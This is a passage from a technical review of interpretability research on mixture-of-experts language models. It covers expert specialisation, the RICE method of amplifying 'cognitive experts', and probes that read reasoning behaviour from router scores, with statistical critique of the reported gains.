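| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.569 | 0.702 | 0.730 | 0.439 | 0.789 |

In layer 4, two tokens predict routing almost as well as the features do, which fits the evidence that early layers route largely by word. The low score in layer 16 may be due to the autoencoder, which reconstructs the hidden state worst there. A classifier using the largest entries of the hidden state reached 0.559.

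Lasy and colleagues next looked for the features that get each expert selected. They defined an expert's margin as its logit minus the score it has to beat. In the toy layer with six experts, expert 4 has a logit of 1.0 and would lose its place if it fell below expert 1's 0.5, so its margin is 0.5. For each feature, they estimated how much the margin would shrink if the feature were absent. They ranked features by how much more each one supported the expert on tokens routed to it than on other tokens, and assigned each feature to at most one expert.

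A language model then described every feature, and the team sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters of similar meaning. The top 20 features of an expert fell into 11.3 clusters on average in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, and into 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. An expert with one coherent domain would have all 20 in one cluster. Random assignment to 50 clusters of equal size would give about 16.6:

$$50 \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

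By this measure, experts are slightly more coherent than chance but far from specializing in a single domain. Both reference points are somewhat unfair. gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts and there are 50 clusters, so even a perfect division would give some experts more than one cluster. Clusters of unequal size would lower the figure expected by chance, bringing it closer to the observed one.

The examples are more persuasive than the averages. A randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b responds to words for physical injury such as "bruised", punctuation in code and legal citations, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. It's hard to think of one job that would cover both injuries and diodes, though a more abstract job could unite some of these.

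Lasy and colleagues also repeated the topic-specialisation test from *Mixtral of Experts* on about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of The Pile. A few experts in gpt-oss-20b received a disproportionately large amount of text from one part, such as computer code. Most experts received text from each part roughly in proportion to its share of the sample.

In the full method, RouterInterp, one language model writes a description of each expert from its top 45 features, and another uses it to predict where the expert runs. The average F1 was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Always guessing that the expert runs would score 0.26, and matching against a list of the expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. So even a description that lists many separate jobs leaves much of an expert's routing unexplained. Some of that gap may come from the autoencoders or the language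 models rather than from the experts.

### The case for distinct roles

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more optimistic in *The Expert Strikes Back*, arguing that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. In their view, labeling such an expert by its domain, LaTeX, is too broad, and labeling it by a token, the bracket, is too shallow.

Some of the evidence comes from classifiers that researchers trained to detect 58 concepts from a few neurons at a time in 12 models. In MoE models, a single neuron inside an expert was often nearly as good as many, while models without experts needed several. The advantage was larger in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6 per cent of its experts per token, than in Mixtral, which runs 25 per cent. It also appeared in a comparison of OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a related model that has no experts and uses seven times as many parameters per token.

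For each concept, however, Herbst and colleagues used only the tokens routed to the best expert in the whole model, which in OLMoE meant choosing from 1,024 experts. The result shows that many concepts have a clean neuron somewhere, which is weaker than showing that a typical expert is devoted to one concept. One neuron in an expert could respond to bruises and another to diodes. Lasy and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work, noting that experts can represent each feature cleanly even when the router sends them a mixture of unrelated ones.

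Herbst and colleagues also had a language model label hundreds of experts. They selected passages by how strongly each expert wrote to the residual stream, because an expert that runs may still output almost nothing. Lasy and colleagues report that most of these labels scored above 0.8 in the original test, but that in their own test the same labelling method scored only 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE.

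The two tests measure different things. The original test drew its passages from the expert's strongest activations and used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so always answering "active" would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues tested the labels on all the text that the router sent to an expert. Both findings can be true if an expert does something describable where its output is strongest and various other things elsewhere. A label based on the strongest activations would then describe them accurately but be misleading as a summary of everything the expert does.

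Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, looked for broader specialists in ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters. They first estimated how much each token in a set of exam questions affected the model's loss, and called the most influential tokens domain-specific. Each expert $e$ then got the score

$$g(e) = P(e \mid D)\,\big[P(\text{specific} \mid e) - P(\text{common} \mid e)\big]$$

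Here $P(e \mid D)$ is how often the expert runs on text from domain $D$, and the bracket is the share of its tokens that are domain-specific minus the share that are common. An expert that runs on 10 per cent of mathematics tokens, 60 per cent of them domain-specific, scores 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.02. An expert that runs three times as often, but on equal shares of domain-specific and common tokens, scores 0.

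Do and colleagues multiplied the router's weight for the highest-scoring expert by 3 and tested the models on a sample of mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. All ten models improved, by 3 to 45 per cent. Amplifying about 1 per cent of experts also helped in most of their later tests. For example, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy in mathematics rose from 74.0 to 87.5 per cent.

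These gains are weak evidence for domain-specific experts. The score uses text from only one domain, so an expert that runs just as often on poetry could still qualify as a mathematics expert. The paper's main comparisons are with the unmodified model, fine-tuning and another steering method, not with amplifying randomly chosen experts.

Some of the paper's results also suggest that the gains have little to do with the domain. In chemistry, gpt-oss-120b improved from 50.2 to 79.2 per cent, but amplifying the "cognitive experts" from *Two Experts Are All You Need*, which are not specific to chemistry, gave 78.0. In biology, gpt-oss-20b improved from 76.4 to 78.7 per cent when the team multiplied the weights of 20 biology experts by 5. Multiplying them by 0.1 gave 77.0, also slightly above the original. Amplifying only the top 5 or top 10 biology experts lowered accuracy to about 73 per cent.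 If these experts held the model's knowledge of biology, accuracy should have risen when the top few were amplified and fallen when all 20 were weakened.

The clearest demonstrations that an expert can have a single role come from small models with an unusual design. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models with 76 to 84 million parameters on Wikipedia text. Each of the 8 layers has 1,024 experts, and every expert is rank-1, in effect a single neuron that detects one direction in the hidden state and writes along one direction.

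The router is different too. It maps each token to a point in a 64-dimensional space where every expert also has a position, then selects the 4 experts whose directions are most similar to the token's. Researchers can inspect an expert's position directly.

Ternovtsii and Bilak decoded each expert's output direction into the words it makes more likely. One expert promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another promotes European capitals. They classify about 15 per cent of the 8,192 experts as clear specialists like these and 65 per cent as moderately polysemantic, meaning that their words fall into more than one category. An expert that writes along one direction can evidently still have more than one meaning, although Ternovtsii and Bilak call the experts monosemantic by construction.

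They then blocked single experts on prompts from the matching category. The probability of time words fell by 33.7 per cent without the time expert, and that of place words fell by 23.2 per cent without the geographic expert. Blocking the number expert or the discourse expert changed almost nothing, because the router rarely selected them for the test prompts. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because a random expert out of 1,024 would almost never have run on the prompt. Blocking other experts that did run would have been more informative.

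Rewriting the geographic expert's output direction cut the probability of place words by 45.8 per cent and left unrelated control prompts unchanged. This stronger result is good causal evidence of that expert's job in that model. Ternovtsii and Bilak report comparable steering in a version with a standard linear router, so the effect may not depend on the type of router. The use of rank-1 experts probably matters more, because an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B or gpt-oss contains many neurons and could do many jobs.

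### Experts that overlap but are not interchangeable

Most of these models send each token to several experts at once. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) tested the natural assumption that each of these experts handles a different part of the hidden state. They studied six models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma 4.

For each expert, they took the hidden states that the router had sent to it and found the 128 directions that captured most of their variation. They then measured how far apart these sets of directions were for different experts and divided that by how much the sets varied between local groups of tokens within a single expert. This ratio would be well above 1 if experts occupied separate parts of the space. Its median over the six models and 18 layers was 0.969, with a range of 0.776 to 1.060.

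The index is a ratio of distances, not the percentage of inputs that experts share. A value of 0.969 means that two experts differ from each other about as much as local groups of tokens within one expert differ from that expert's overall pattern. The directions in which a token's hidden state varies would therefore give little indication of which expert receives it.

Yet in all 18 layers, the selected experts' directions captured the token better than those of other experts with a similar load, so the selection isn't arbitrary. The other experts' directions left more of the hidden state unexplained, by a median factor of 1.28.

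Tian and colleagues then asked whether selected experts complement each other. They ranked a token's experts by router score and calculated how much of the hidden state that was still unexplained each one would cover. They did this for 39 combinations of rank and layer across OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE.

The answer depends on what the comparison keeps fixed. Replacing both the expert and the higher-ranked experts before it made every selected expert after the first look worse than the controls. The higher-ranked experts had already covered most of what a well-chosen expert could add. When those experts were kept fixed and only the one under test was replaced, the selected expert beat the control candidates in all 39 settings. It also beat the strongest expert the router had passed over.

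An expert's companions still don't make it more valuable. Suppose the selected expert covers 10 per cent of what its actual companions leave uncovered, and the runner-up covers 7 per cent. With a different set of companions, they cover 30 and 22 per cent. The selected expert leads both times, but by only 3 points with its actual companions and by 8 with the others. Tian and colleagues found a smaller lead with the actual companions in all 39 settings. The router seems to pick experts because each suits the token, not because they fill one another's gaps.

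Experts that cover the same directions can still compute different things from similar inputs, so they aren't necessarily redundant. Adding the next selected expert improved next-token prediction in 24 of the 39 settings, and the other 15 results were inconclusive. In layer 16 of OLMoE, the second expert reduced the loss by 0.091 and the eighth by only 0.003. Tian and colleagues call the overall pattern coherent overlap. This pattern fits the geometry argument well, but experts may still have distinct jobs in what they output.

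### What removing one expert would show

The accounts lead to different expectations about what happens when a researcher removes an expert:

| Account of experts | Expected effect of removing one |
|---|---|
| One job each | One kind of output gets worse wherever it occurs, and little else changes |
| Superposed specialisation | Several unrelated kinds of output get worse |
| Geometry of hidden states | Tokens in one region are affected, which may not match any category that people use |
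| Coherent overlap | Other experts suited to the same tokens take over part of the work, and losing a low-ranked expert usually matters less |

The last two rows can be true together with either of the first two. In practice, it is hard to tell one job from several. If a supposed planning expert also handled text about injuries and diodes, removing it would impair planning just as it would if planning were its only job. Only tests on medical and electronic text would reveal its other jobs. Ternovtsii and Bilak's unrelated control prompts partly addressed this problem, but a standard expert would need a much broader set.

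Such a test also has to cover text that the model generates, since Wang and colleagues' cuts to gpt-oss-20b did little harm on prompts.

"Planning expert" is safest as shorthand for an expert, in a particular layer of a particular model, that runs more often on planning text than on the rest of the reasoning trace. The expert may also do other things. Olson and colleagues' expert 89 could be called a "doubt expert" in this sense because it ran on "Wait", but it also ran on "microscope", so it was not devoted to doubt. To justify a stronger label, a researcher would have to show that the association recurs on other datasets, that the expert runs little on unrelated text, and that removing it impairs planning more than removing other experts that were active at the same time.

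## Experts tied to thinking tokens, and the effect of amplifying them

If some experts direct a model's reasoning, giving them more weight should change how well it reasons. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Two Experts Are All You Need* with RICE (Reinforcing Cognitive Experts), a method that finds experts that tend to run at the tag opening the reasoning trace, then multiplies their gate weights. Amplifying two experts raised DeepSeek-R1's score on a set of competition problems from 73.3 to 83.3 per cent. But the gain nearly disappears in the paper's larger test, which averages over many responses to each problem.

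### Scoring experts by a marker token

RICE scores experts with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often an expert $e$ runs at a marker token $x$ with how often it runs on all tokens:

$$\text{PMI}(x, e) = \log_2 \frac{p(e \mid x)}{p(e)}$$

A PMI of 0 means the expert runs as often at the marker as elsewhere, and each additional point means it runs twice as often at the marker. Normalised PMI (nPMI) divides PMI by $-\log_2 p(x, e)$, where $p(x, e)$ is the share of all tokens at which the marker and the expert occur together. It ranges from −1, when they never occur together, to 1, when they occur only together.

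A reasoning model normally has one opening tag per response. Take $M$ responses with $T$ tokens in total, and an expert that runs at $k$ of the $M$ opening tags and on $K$ tokens overall. Its score is

$$\text{nPMI} = \frac{\log_2 (k/M) + \log_2 (T/K)}{\log_2 (T/k)}$$

For example, DeepSeek-R1's responses to the 2024 problems average 9,219 tokens, so 30 responses of that length contain 276,570 tokens. Suppose an expert runs at 27 of the 30 opening tags and on 5,000 tokens overall. It runs at 90 per cent of opening tags and on 1.8 per cent of all tokens, so its rate at opening tags is about 50 times its overall rate. The PMI is 5.64, the divisor is 13.32, and the nPMI is about 0.42. If the expert ran at the same 27 tags but on only 50 tokens overall, the nPMI would be about 0.92.

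The first of these experts activates 5,000 times, and 4,973 of those activations are on tokens other than the opening tag. An expert can therefore have a clearly positive score even if it activates almost entirely on other tokens.

Some experts scored highly at both the opening and closing tags. Wang and colleagues wanted experts that start reasoning rather than end it, so they combined three values:

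$$\text{score}(e) = \text{nPMI}(\text{open}, e) - \text{nPMI}(\text{close}, e) - \text{nPMI}(\text{"Alternatively"}, e)$$

The model often uses "Alternatively" to switch to another approach. The score subtracts the values for the other two markers, so an expert scores higher if it is absent there. An expert with values of 0.42 for "Alternatively", 0.40 for the closing tag and −0.10 for the third marker scores only 0.12. If it never ran at a closing tag, the second value would be −1 and the total would be 1.52. But the average DeepSeek-R1 expert runs on only 3 per cent of tokens, so its absence from 30 closing tags would not be unusual.

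### The experts at the top of the list

Wang and colleagues recorded DeepSeek-R1's routing on 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. These experts had the highest scores:

| Subject | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | layer 39, expert 182 | layer 29, expert 126 | layer 14, expert 114 |
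| Physics | layer 29, expert 126 | layer 39, expert 182 | layer 36, expert 53 |
| Chemistry | layer 7, expert 197 | layer 39, expert 182 | layer 22, expert 37 |
| Biology | layer 42, expert 194 | layer 22, expert 37 | layer 37, expert 241 |

The same two experts rank highest in mathematics and physics. Both are also in the top five for chemistry, but neither is in the top five for biology. Wang and colleagues interpret the overlap as a reasoning strategy that the model uses across subjects, "likely focusing on symbolic manipulation and structured logical inference".

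A simpler explanation for the overlap is that the opening tag is the same token every time, in nearly the same place, right after the question and the marker that opens the model's turn. In the prompts that Wang and colleagues print for their comparison methods, the tag is already included, so the model doesn't generate it. Since routing depends heavily on the token and its immediate surroundings, the same experts should recur at the tag in every subject. An expert running at 27 of 30 opening tags is therefore closer to one observation repeated 30 times than to 30 independent observations.

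The ranking would also produce "cognitive experts" even if none existed. The router selects eight experts in each MoE layer at every token, including the opening tag, and some of those eight must score highest. Comparing the opening tag with other fixed tokens, such as the marker that opens the user's turn, would help show whether it is special.

The different list for biology may be only weak evidence about biology. The paper's accuracy figures are consistent with a split of 86 physics, 93 chemistry and 19 biology questions, so the biology ranking was probably computed from 19 opening tags. $K$ also varies by subject, so an expert that runs often on biology text gets a lower score there, even if it runs at every opening tag.

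The experts for different subjects overlap less in Qwen3-235B, the other model in the paper. Its top two experts for physics differ from its top two for chemistry, and the two that RICE amplifies for mathematics are not in any other subject's list. The mathematics row in the table of Qwen3-235B's experts appears to be wrong, because it is identical to DeepSeek-R1's and includes expert 182, although Qwen3-235B has only 128 experts per layer.

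Wang and colleagues present cognitive experts only as a hypothetical construct, so the case for them depends on the effect of amplifying them.

### Multiplying the gate weight

RICE leaves the router's selection alone in the layer it edits. If the router has selected a cognitive expert for a token, RICE multiplies that expert's gate weight by a number $\beta$:

$$g_i' = \begin{cases} \beta g_i & \text{if } i \in S \text{ and } i \in P \\ g_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

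Here $S$ is the set of selected experts and $P$ is the set of cognitive experts. Forcing an expert, by contrast, would also make it run on tokens for which the router did not select it.

In the toy layer from the first section, expert 4 has a gate weight of 0.269 and outputs (0, 2). The routed sum is about (2.92, 0.54). With $\beta = 64$, expert 4's weight becomes 17.2 and the sum becomes (2.92, 34.4). This changes the mix of experts and also makes the layer's output much larger. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 again would give (0.16, 1.92), which keeps the new mix but removes the increase in scale.

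The edit also applies wherever the expert runs, not only at the tag. For the expert in the worked example, more than 99 per cent of the amplified activations would be on other tokens. An improvement would show that giving the expert extra weight on those tokens is useful, but not that its role at the opening tag contributed to the improvement.

### Results on competition mathematics

Wang and colleagues tried nine multipliers with one to five experts on AIME 2024. They settled on two experts and a multiplier of 64, then used the same settings on AIME 2025. The main results come from one response per problem under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token:

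| Model and test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, RICE | Tokens, original | Tokens, RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 83.3% | 9,219 | 8,317 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 63.3% | 73.3% | 11,310 | 12,072 |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 10,956 | 10,722 |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 73.3% | 15,013 | 13,935 |

Responses became shorter in three of the four cases. Scores for underthinking, or abandoning lines of thought too early, improved in all four. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 12.0 to 10.2 (lower is better).

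The paper's example of better reasoning is weaker evidence of improvement than its scores. On a problem asking for the side length of a hexagon, the original model proposes the correct answer, 80, but then replaces it with 1200/23. In the abridged trace, the edited model has difficulty with several approaches, suggests that the answer may be related to the harmonic mean of three lengths, and settles on 80. This looks more like keeping a lucky guess than reasoning more deeply.

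The search over settings shows how accuracy on AIME 2024 varied with the multiplier. The original model scored 73.3 per cent.

| Multiplier | Top two experts | Top two, weights rescaled | Top five experts | Two random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| 4 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 73.3 |
| 8 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| 16 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 32 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
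| 64 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| 128 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 13.3 | 63.3 |
| 256 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 |
| 512 | 46.7 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 63.3 |

At high multipliers, the model breaks down and repeats meaningless tokens. This happens sooner with five experts than with two. Rescaling the weights prevents the breakdown, which may be because it keeps their total from growing. If eight selected experts start with equal weights that add up to 1, multiplying one weight by 64 raises the total to about 9, and multiplying it by 512 raises the total to about 65. Rescaling brings the total back to 1, and the amplified expert gets 90 per cent of it in the first case and 99 per cent in the second.

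The comparison with a random pair of experts is the best evidence that the choice of experts matters. Averaged over multipliers from 2 to 128, the model scored 79.5 per cent with the top two experts amplified and 70.5 per cent with the random pair amplified. But there was only one random pair, and it is a weak control if the router selected those two experts less often than the top two.

### How much of the gain is chance

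Each AIME set has 30 problems, so a gain of ten points is three problems. The standard error of a single score of 73.3 per cent is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.733 \times 0.267}{30}} \approx 0.081$$

or about eight points. This is somewhat too pessimistic for a comparison on the same problems, where only the problems whose result changes matter. But even if RICE fixed three problems and broke none, chance alone would produce a split of three to nothing, in one direction or the other, a quarter of the time.

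Another problem with the AIME 2024 result is that Wang and colleagues chose the number of experts and the multiplier on that same set. Fewer than a third of their 45 settings scored above the original model, and the best of many noisy scores usually overstates how good its setting is. With the top two experts amplified, the score is 83.3 at a multiplier of 4, 73.3 at 8, and 80.0 at 16. It's hard to see why a real effect would vanish at 8, so swings of ten points are probably noise.

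Greedy decoding makes such swings likely. A tiny change in the model's internal values can change one token, after which the rest of a 9,000-token response may be different. Repeated sampling averages over these accidents. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues generated 16 responses per problem with random sampling, using the settings that the models' developers recommend:

| Model and test | Average accuracy, original | Average accuracy, RICE |
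|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 74.8% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 68.5% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2024 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, AIME 2025 | 82.7% | 82.1% |

Both models improved by about one point on AIME 2024, the set used for tuning, and got slightly worse on AIME 2025. Each figure is based on 480 responses, so the standard error of a difference is at most about three points. The results are consistent with no effect, and they make a true ten-point gain under sampling very unlikely.

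The sampled results also cast doubt on the greedy baselines. The original Qwen3-235B averaged 82.7 per cent on AIME 2025 with its recommended sampling settings, but scored only 66.7 per cent with greedy decoding. RICE raised the greedy score to 73.3 per cent, still well below the original model's sampled average.

Wang and colleagues suggest that sampling "partially dilutes" the effect and argue that RICE is useful because it gets the right answer in a single attempt. RICE may counteract some weakness of greedy decoding, but that would be a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. If these experts directed the model's reasoning, amplifying them should help under both decoding methods, since the edit to the experts is the same in each.

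They also measured how often at least one of eight sampled responses was correct. This rate rose by 0.9 and 1.6 points for DeepSeek-R1. For Qwen3-235B, it fell by 1.4 points on AIME 2024 and rose by 1.4 on AIME 2025.

The rescaled version gives another reason for caution, because it scored 63.3 per cent on AIME 2025, the same as the original model under greedy decoding. If the ten-point gain without rescaling is real, it seems to depend on making the layer's output larger, not just on giving the two experts a greater share of it.

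RICE's advantage over simpler methods is also small. In their NeurIPS 2025 abstract, Wang and colleagues claim that RICE "substantially outperforms" prompting and decoding constraints. But in the greedy decoding tests on DeepSeek-R1, RICE, a prompt and a decoding constraint all raised AIME 2025 accuracy to 73.3 per cent. The prompt told the model, among other things, to complete every idea, and the constraint limited how readily the model could produce marker tokens such as "Alternatively". On AIME 2024, RICE solved two more problems than the prompt and one more than the constraint.

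### Other subjects and general ability

To see whether the experts help outside mathematics, Wang and colleagues applied each subject's top two to all four subjects. Mathematics and physics share the same pair, so they have a single row:

| Source of the amplified experts | AIME 2024 | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 73.3 | 91.9 | 49.5 | 79.0 |
| Mathematics or physics | 83.3 | 89.5 | 50.4 | 79.0 |
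| Chemistry | 80.0 | 95.4 | 52.7 | 68.4 |
| Biology | 73.3 | 93.0 | 47.3 | 73.9 |

Wang and colleagues report that amplifying the mathematics pair raised the average over the four columns from 73.4 to 75.6 per cent, and they call this good generalisation. But the whole gain comes from AIME 2024, the set they used for tuning. When the other three percentages are converted to question counts, the model with the pair amplified got two fewer questions right in physics, one more in chemistry and the same number in biology, for a total of about 139 out of 198, compared with 140 for the original model.

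Choosing which experts to amplify by subject doesn't reliably help either. With the chemistry experts amplified, the model answered about three more chemistry questions correctly, but with the biology experts amplified, it answered one fewer biology question correctly. Both changes are small enough to be noise.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether RICE damages general ability. They drew 50 of the 500 queries in ArenaHard, a test of how well models handle varied instructions, and had GPT-4-Turbo compare DeepSeek-R1's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The original scored 91 per cent, and the edited versions scored between 92 and 94. With 50 queries, the standard error is about four points, so the test can rule out serious damage but can't establish an improvement. Average length rose from 2,919 tokens to 2,933 with the mathematics experts and to 3,332 with the chemistry experts.

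### Later tests and related methods

The most direct later comparison comes from Do and colleagues, who used RICE as a baseline for their own method of amplifying domain-specific experts. They built their code on RICE's public implementation and tested it on models that the original paper had not covered. These are average accuracies over four subjects in MMLU-Pro and three in GPQA Diamond, in per cent:

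| Model | MMLU-Pro, original | MMLU-Pro, RICE | GPQA Diamond, original | GPQA Diamond, RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 81.7 | 82.4 | 64.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63.4 | 61.0 | 52.5 | 53.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.8 | 82.1 | 65.6 | 64.1 |

RICE raised scores on MMLU-Pro in three of the four models, but only gpt-oss-120b gained more than a point. It lowered scores on GPQA Diamond in three of the four. The largest drop was in chemistry with Qwen3-30B-Thinking, from 47.3 to 20.4 per cent, or about 25 fewer correct answers out of 93. This drop is far too large to be noise, so amplifying these experts can substantially reduce accuracy.

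The AIME results were mixed too. RICE raised AIME 2024 scores by about seven points in both models tested, Qwen3-30B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. On AIME 2025, it left the Qwen model's score unchanged and lowered gpt-oss-20b's from 66.3 to 46.7 per cent.

This is not a clean replication, because Do and colleagues stood to benefit from a weak baseline. Qwen3-30B-Instruct also isn't a reasoning model, so it has no tagged reasoning trace. The gpt-oss models mark their reasoning differently, so computing RICE's score for them requires substitute markers. Some of the original scores also look too low. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the reasoning version, scored 15.6 points below the Instruct version on MMLU-Pro. If the test cut off long responses before the answer, for example, an edit that shortened them would raise accuracy without improving the reasoning.

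*Ban&Pick* (2025) suggests that amplifying an expert can help even if the expert has no link to thinking tokens. It starts from the idea that load balancing during training leaves a few highly influential experts underused. It reinforces those experts in DeepSeek and Qwen3 models and reports accuracy gains in mathematics, code and general reasoning. RICE's experts might likewise help because they strongly affect the output, regardless of what they do at the opening tag.

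In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) select what they call driver experts by perturbing the router's scores and measuring how much the model's predictions change. They then multiply the chosen experts' logits by a factor such as 1.2 before the softmax. Unlike RICE, this can also change which experts the router selects. Amplifying driver experts raised accuracy by an average of 3.00 per cent, compared with 2.08 per cent for experts chosen by domain.

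Hu and colleagues also reduced the weight of driver experts, which lowered DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy at recognising emotions in dialogue from 60.8 to 51.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues tried only multipliers above 1. If their two experts are important for reasoning, reducing their weights should make DeepSeek-R1 worse at it. The models in *What Gets Activated* are not reasoning models, so its results don't settle the question for DeepSeek-R1.

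*Routes of Reasoning* comes closer because it covers four reasoning models and selects experts associated with whole sentences labelled by behaviour, rather than with one tag per response. It reports that boosting these experts did not reliably improve accuracy.

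## Reading planning, checking and concluding from router scores

Using the behaviour labels in *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind RICE) also train a linear probe to predict a sentence's label from router logits. The probe does about as well as one that uses the residual stream, so routing contains a good deal of information about reasoning behaviour. It is less clear how much of this information goes beyond the wording of the trace.

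### Labelling six behaviours

Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote the 330 traces while solving 150 school-level mathematics word problems from GSM8K, 150 problems from the broader NuminaMath collection, and 30 problems from the 2023 AIME. Wang and colleagues split the traces into 78,955 segments, each a sentence or clause, with a median length of 16 tokens. GPT-5.5 then read each segment together with the full trace and labeled the segment with one of six categories. The examples below are invented and use the problem of finding a man's speed against a current.

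| Behaviour | What the segment does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Proposes how to proceed | "I'll write an equation for his speed." |
| Execution | Produces a new calculation or deduction | "Then v = 12 − 2 = 10." |
| Restatement | Repeats the problem or an earlier result | "The current flows at 2 km/h." |
| Fact | Brings in outside knowledge | "Speed is distance divided by time." |
| Reflection | Checks, questions, corrects or revises earlier work | "Should I have added the current?" |
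| Conclusion | States a result or closes a subgoal | "His speed is 8 km/h." |

A segment's label depends on what the segment does at that point in the trace. An equation such as v = 10 is execution when the model first derives it and restatement when the model repeats it later, so GPT-5.5 needed the full trace.

The word "Wait" alone doesn't make a segment reflection. "Wait, so v must be 10" is execution because it derives something new. "That would make him faster against the current than with it" is reflection because it questions a result, even though it has no typical doubt word. Wang and colleagues revised their instructions during a pilot on 20 traces to stop GPT-5.5 from labelling segments as reflection because of their opening words. In the final labels, 29 per cent of reflection segments have no doubt marker, and 13 per cent of execution segments have one.

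Searching for doubt markers would therefore be a poor substitute for the labels. In a trace with 400 execution segments and 150 reflection segments, the search would find about 107 reflection segments and 52 execution segments, so about a third of the results would be wrong.

The boundary between planning and reflection is less intuitive. In one trace, the model reaches the answer 225, then writes "Wait, is that all?" and "Let me check again." The first sentence counts as reflection because it expresses doubt, and the second counts as planning because it proposes what to do next. The recomputation that follows would mostly be execution. One episode of checking can therefore have three labels, and a probe that detects reflection may mainly detect expressed doubt. This also affects how to interpret the paper's steering experiments, which shorten traces by suppressing planning experts.

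The labels describe a sentence's role, not whether it is correct, but *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) reports that routing can also distinguish correct steps from wrong ones.

### From 128 scores to a behaviour

The probe's input is the list of 128 router logits for one token in one layer. Wang and colleagues subtract the average of the 128 logits from each of them, which removes a shared offset that has no effect on routing. They then rescale each logit so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training tokens. For the resulting list $x$, the probe calculates the probability of each behaviour $b$:

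$$P(b \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_b \cdot x + c_b}}{\sum_{b'} e^{w_{b'} \cdot x + c_{b'}}}$$

Here $w_b$ is a list of 128 learned weights and $c_b$ is a learned constant. Training adjusts them to give the correct labels a high probability and penalizes large weights to reduce overfitting. The probe has only 6 × 128 = 768 weights and six constants.

In the toy layer with six experts, the logits average 0.33, so the centred logits of experts 2 and 4 are 1.67 and 0.67. This example ignores the rescaling and assumes that the probe's learned weights are 1 on expert 2 for planning, 1 on expert 4 for reflection, and 0 elsewhere. Planning then scores 1.67 and reflection 0.67, so the probe predicts planning.

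Wang and colleagues trained the probes on 219 problems, used 49 others to choose the layer and the penalty strength, and measured final scores on the remaining 62. No problem was in more than one group, so the probes couldn't score well by recognising passages from the training problems.

The macro-F1 scores for single tokens and for whole segments were:

| Input to the probe | Numbers per token | Tokens | Segments |
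|---|---|---|---|
| Router logits, layer 12 | 128 | 0.608 | 0.708 |
| Router logits, layers 8 to 16 | 1,152 | 0.659 | 0.731 |
| Residual stream, best single layer | 2,048 | 0.658 | 0.743 |
| Residual stream, layers 8 to 16, compressed | 1,152 | 0.657 | 0.736 |

Always guessing the most common behaviour scores 0.096. A single router layer scores far higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.584 to 0.630 for tokens, but is five points below the best residual-stream layer. Combining nine router layers closes the gap for tokens, and adding more doesn't help.

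### What the match with the residual stream means

The probe that read router scores from nine layers had an advantage over the probe that read the residual stream at one layer, because it could combine information from different depths. Wang and colleagues therefore also gave a probe the residual stream from the same nine layers, compressed to 128 numbers per layer to match the width of the router scores. The router probe scored 0.2 points higher than this probe on tokens and 0.5 points lower on segments, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

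This control weakens one of the paper's arguments for the router probe. Wang and colleagues stress that the probe matches the residual stream with about half as many numbers. But the compressed residual stream does this too, and the compression method, principal component analysis, doesn't use the behaviour labels. It keeps only the directions in which the hidden state varies most. Behaviour seems easy to find in many summaries of the hidden state, including the router's 128 scores. The router's practical advantage is that the model already calculates these scores.

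The residual probe and the router also have different inputs. The probe uses the hidden state at the start of a layer, whereas the router receives it after that layer's attention has added information from earlier tokens. The residual scores therefore don't exactly measure the information available to the router.

Wang and colleagues write in summary that the experts the router selects reveal the behaviour, but the main probes use the scores of all 128 experts, including the 120 that don't run. Another probe provides better evidence about selections because it used only how often each expert in four layers ran during a segment. Its macro-F1 was 0.701 on new traces from the same dataset, and lower on other datasets. These figures come from a larger collection of traces, so they aren't directly comparable with the table, but the selections appear to retain most of the information.

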